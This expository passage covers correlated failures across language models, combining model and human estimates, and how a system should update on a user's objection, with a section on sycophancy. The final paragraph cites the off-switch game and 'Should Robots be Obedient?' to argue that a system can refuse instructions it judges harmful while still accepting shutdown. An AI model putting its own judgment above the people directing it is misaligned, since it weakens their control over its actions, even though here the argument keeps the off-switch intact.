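The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, could have got those problems right.

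A system may learn more from a person than from a model that is more accurate than that person. Suppose another model is as accurate as the system, and their errors have a correlation of 0.77. Averaging their estimates reduces the system's typical error by 6%. Suppose also that a person's errors are one and a half times as large as the system's, but have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. Giving the person's estimate the weight that minimizes the error, about 26%, reduces it by 10%.

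### When a user disagrees

A well-calibrated system should treat a user's objection as evidence, weighted by how much more likely the objection is if the answer is wrong than if it is right. If users object to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, an objection is eight times as likely when the answer is wrong. A system that gave its answer a 95% chance of being right should then lower its estimate to 70%, while one that gave its answer a 60% chance should lower it to 16% and withdraw the answer. If users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, neither system should change its estimate.

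The system should then check its work if it can. Suppose a second attempt would repeat 98% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. If the system gets the same result again, its credence should rise from 70% back to 92%. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that checking is also the best protection against sycophancy, at least for questions with answers that a model can work out.

If the user repeats the objection without giving a new reason, the system should hardly change its view, because people who have already objected tend to insist whether or not they are right. A reason should count for much more, because the system can test it. The system should also report its inside view separately, as Lewis advises people to do, so that the user doesn't mistake her own opinion for independent confirmation.

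If the user tells the system to stop, it can stop and still say that it thinks she is mistaken. The off-switch game supports this kind of yielding, because her veto always leads to the safe outcome of 0. Obeying an instruction to go ahead, however, could lead to the loss of 20. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot can improve on the decisions of the person giving it orders only by sometimes disobeying. A system can get some of that benefit by refusing to carry out an act it expects to be harmful, while still letting the user switch it off.
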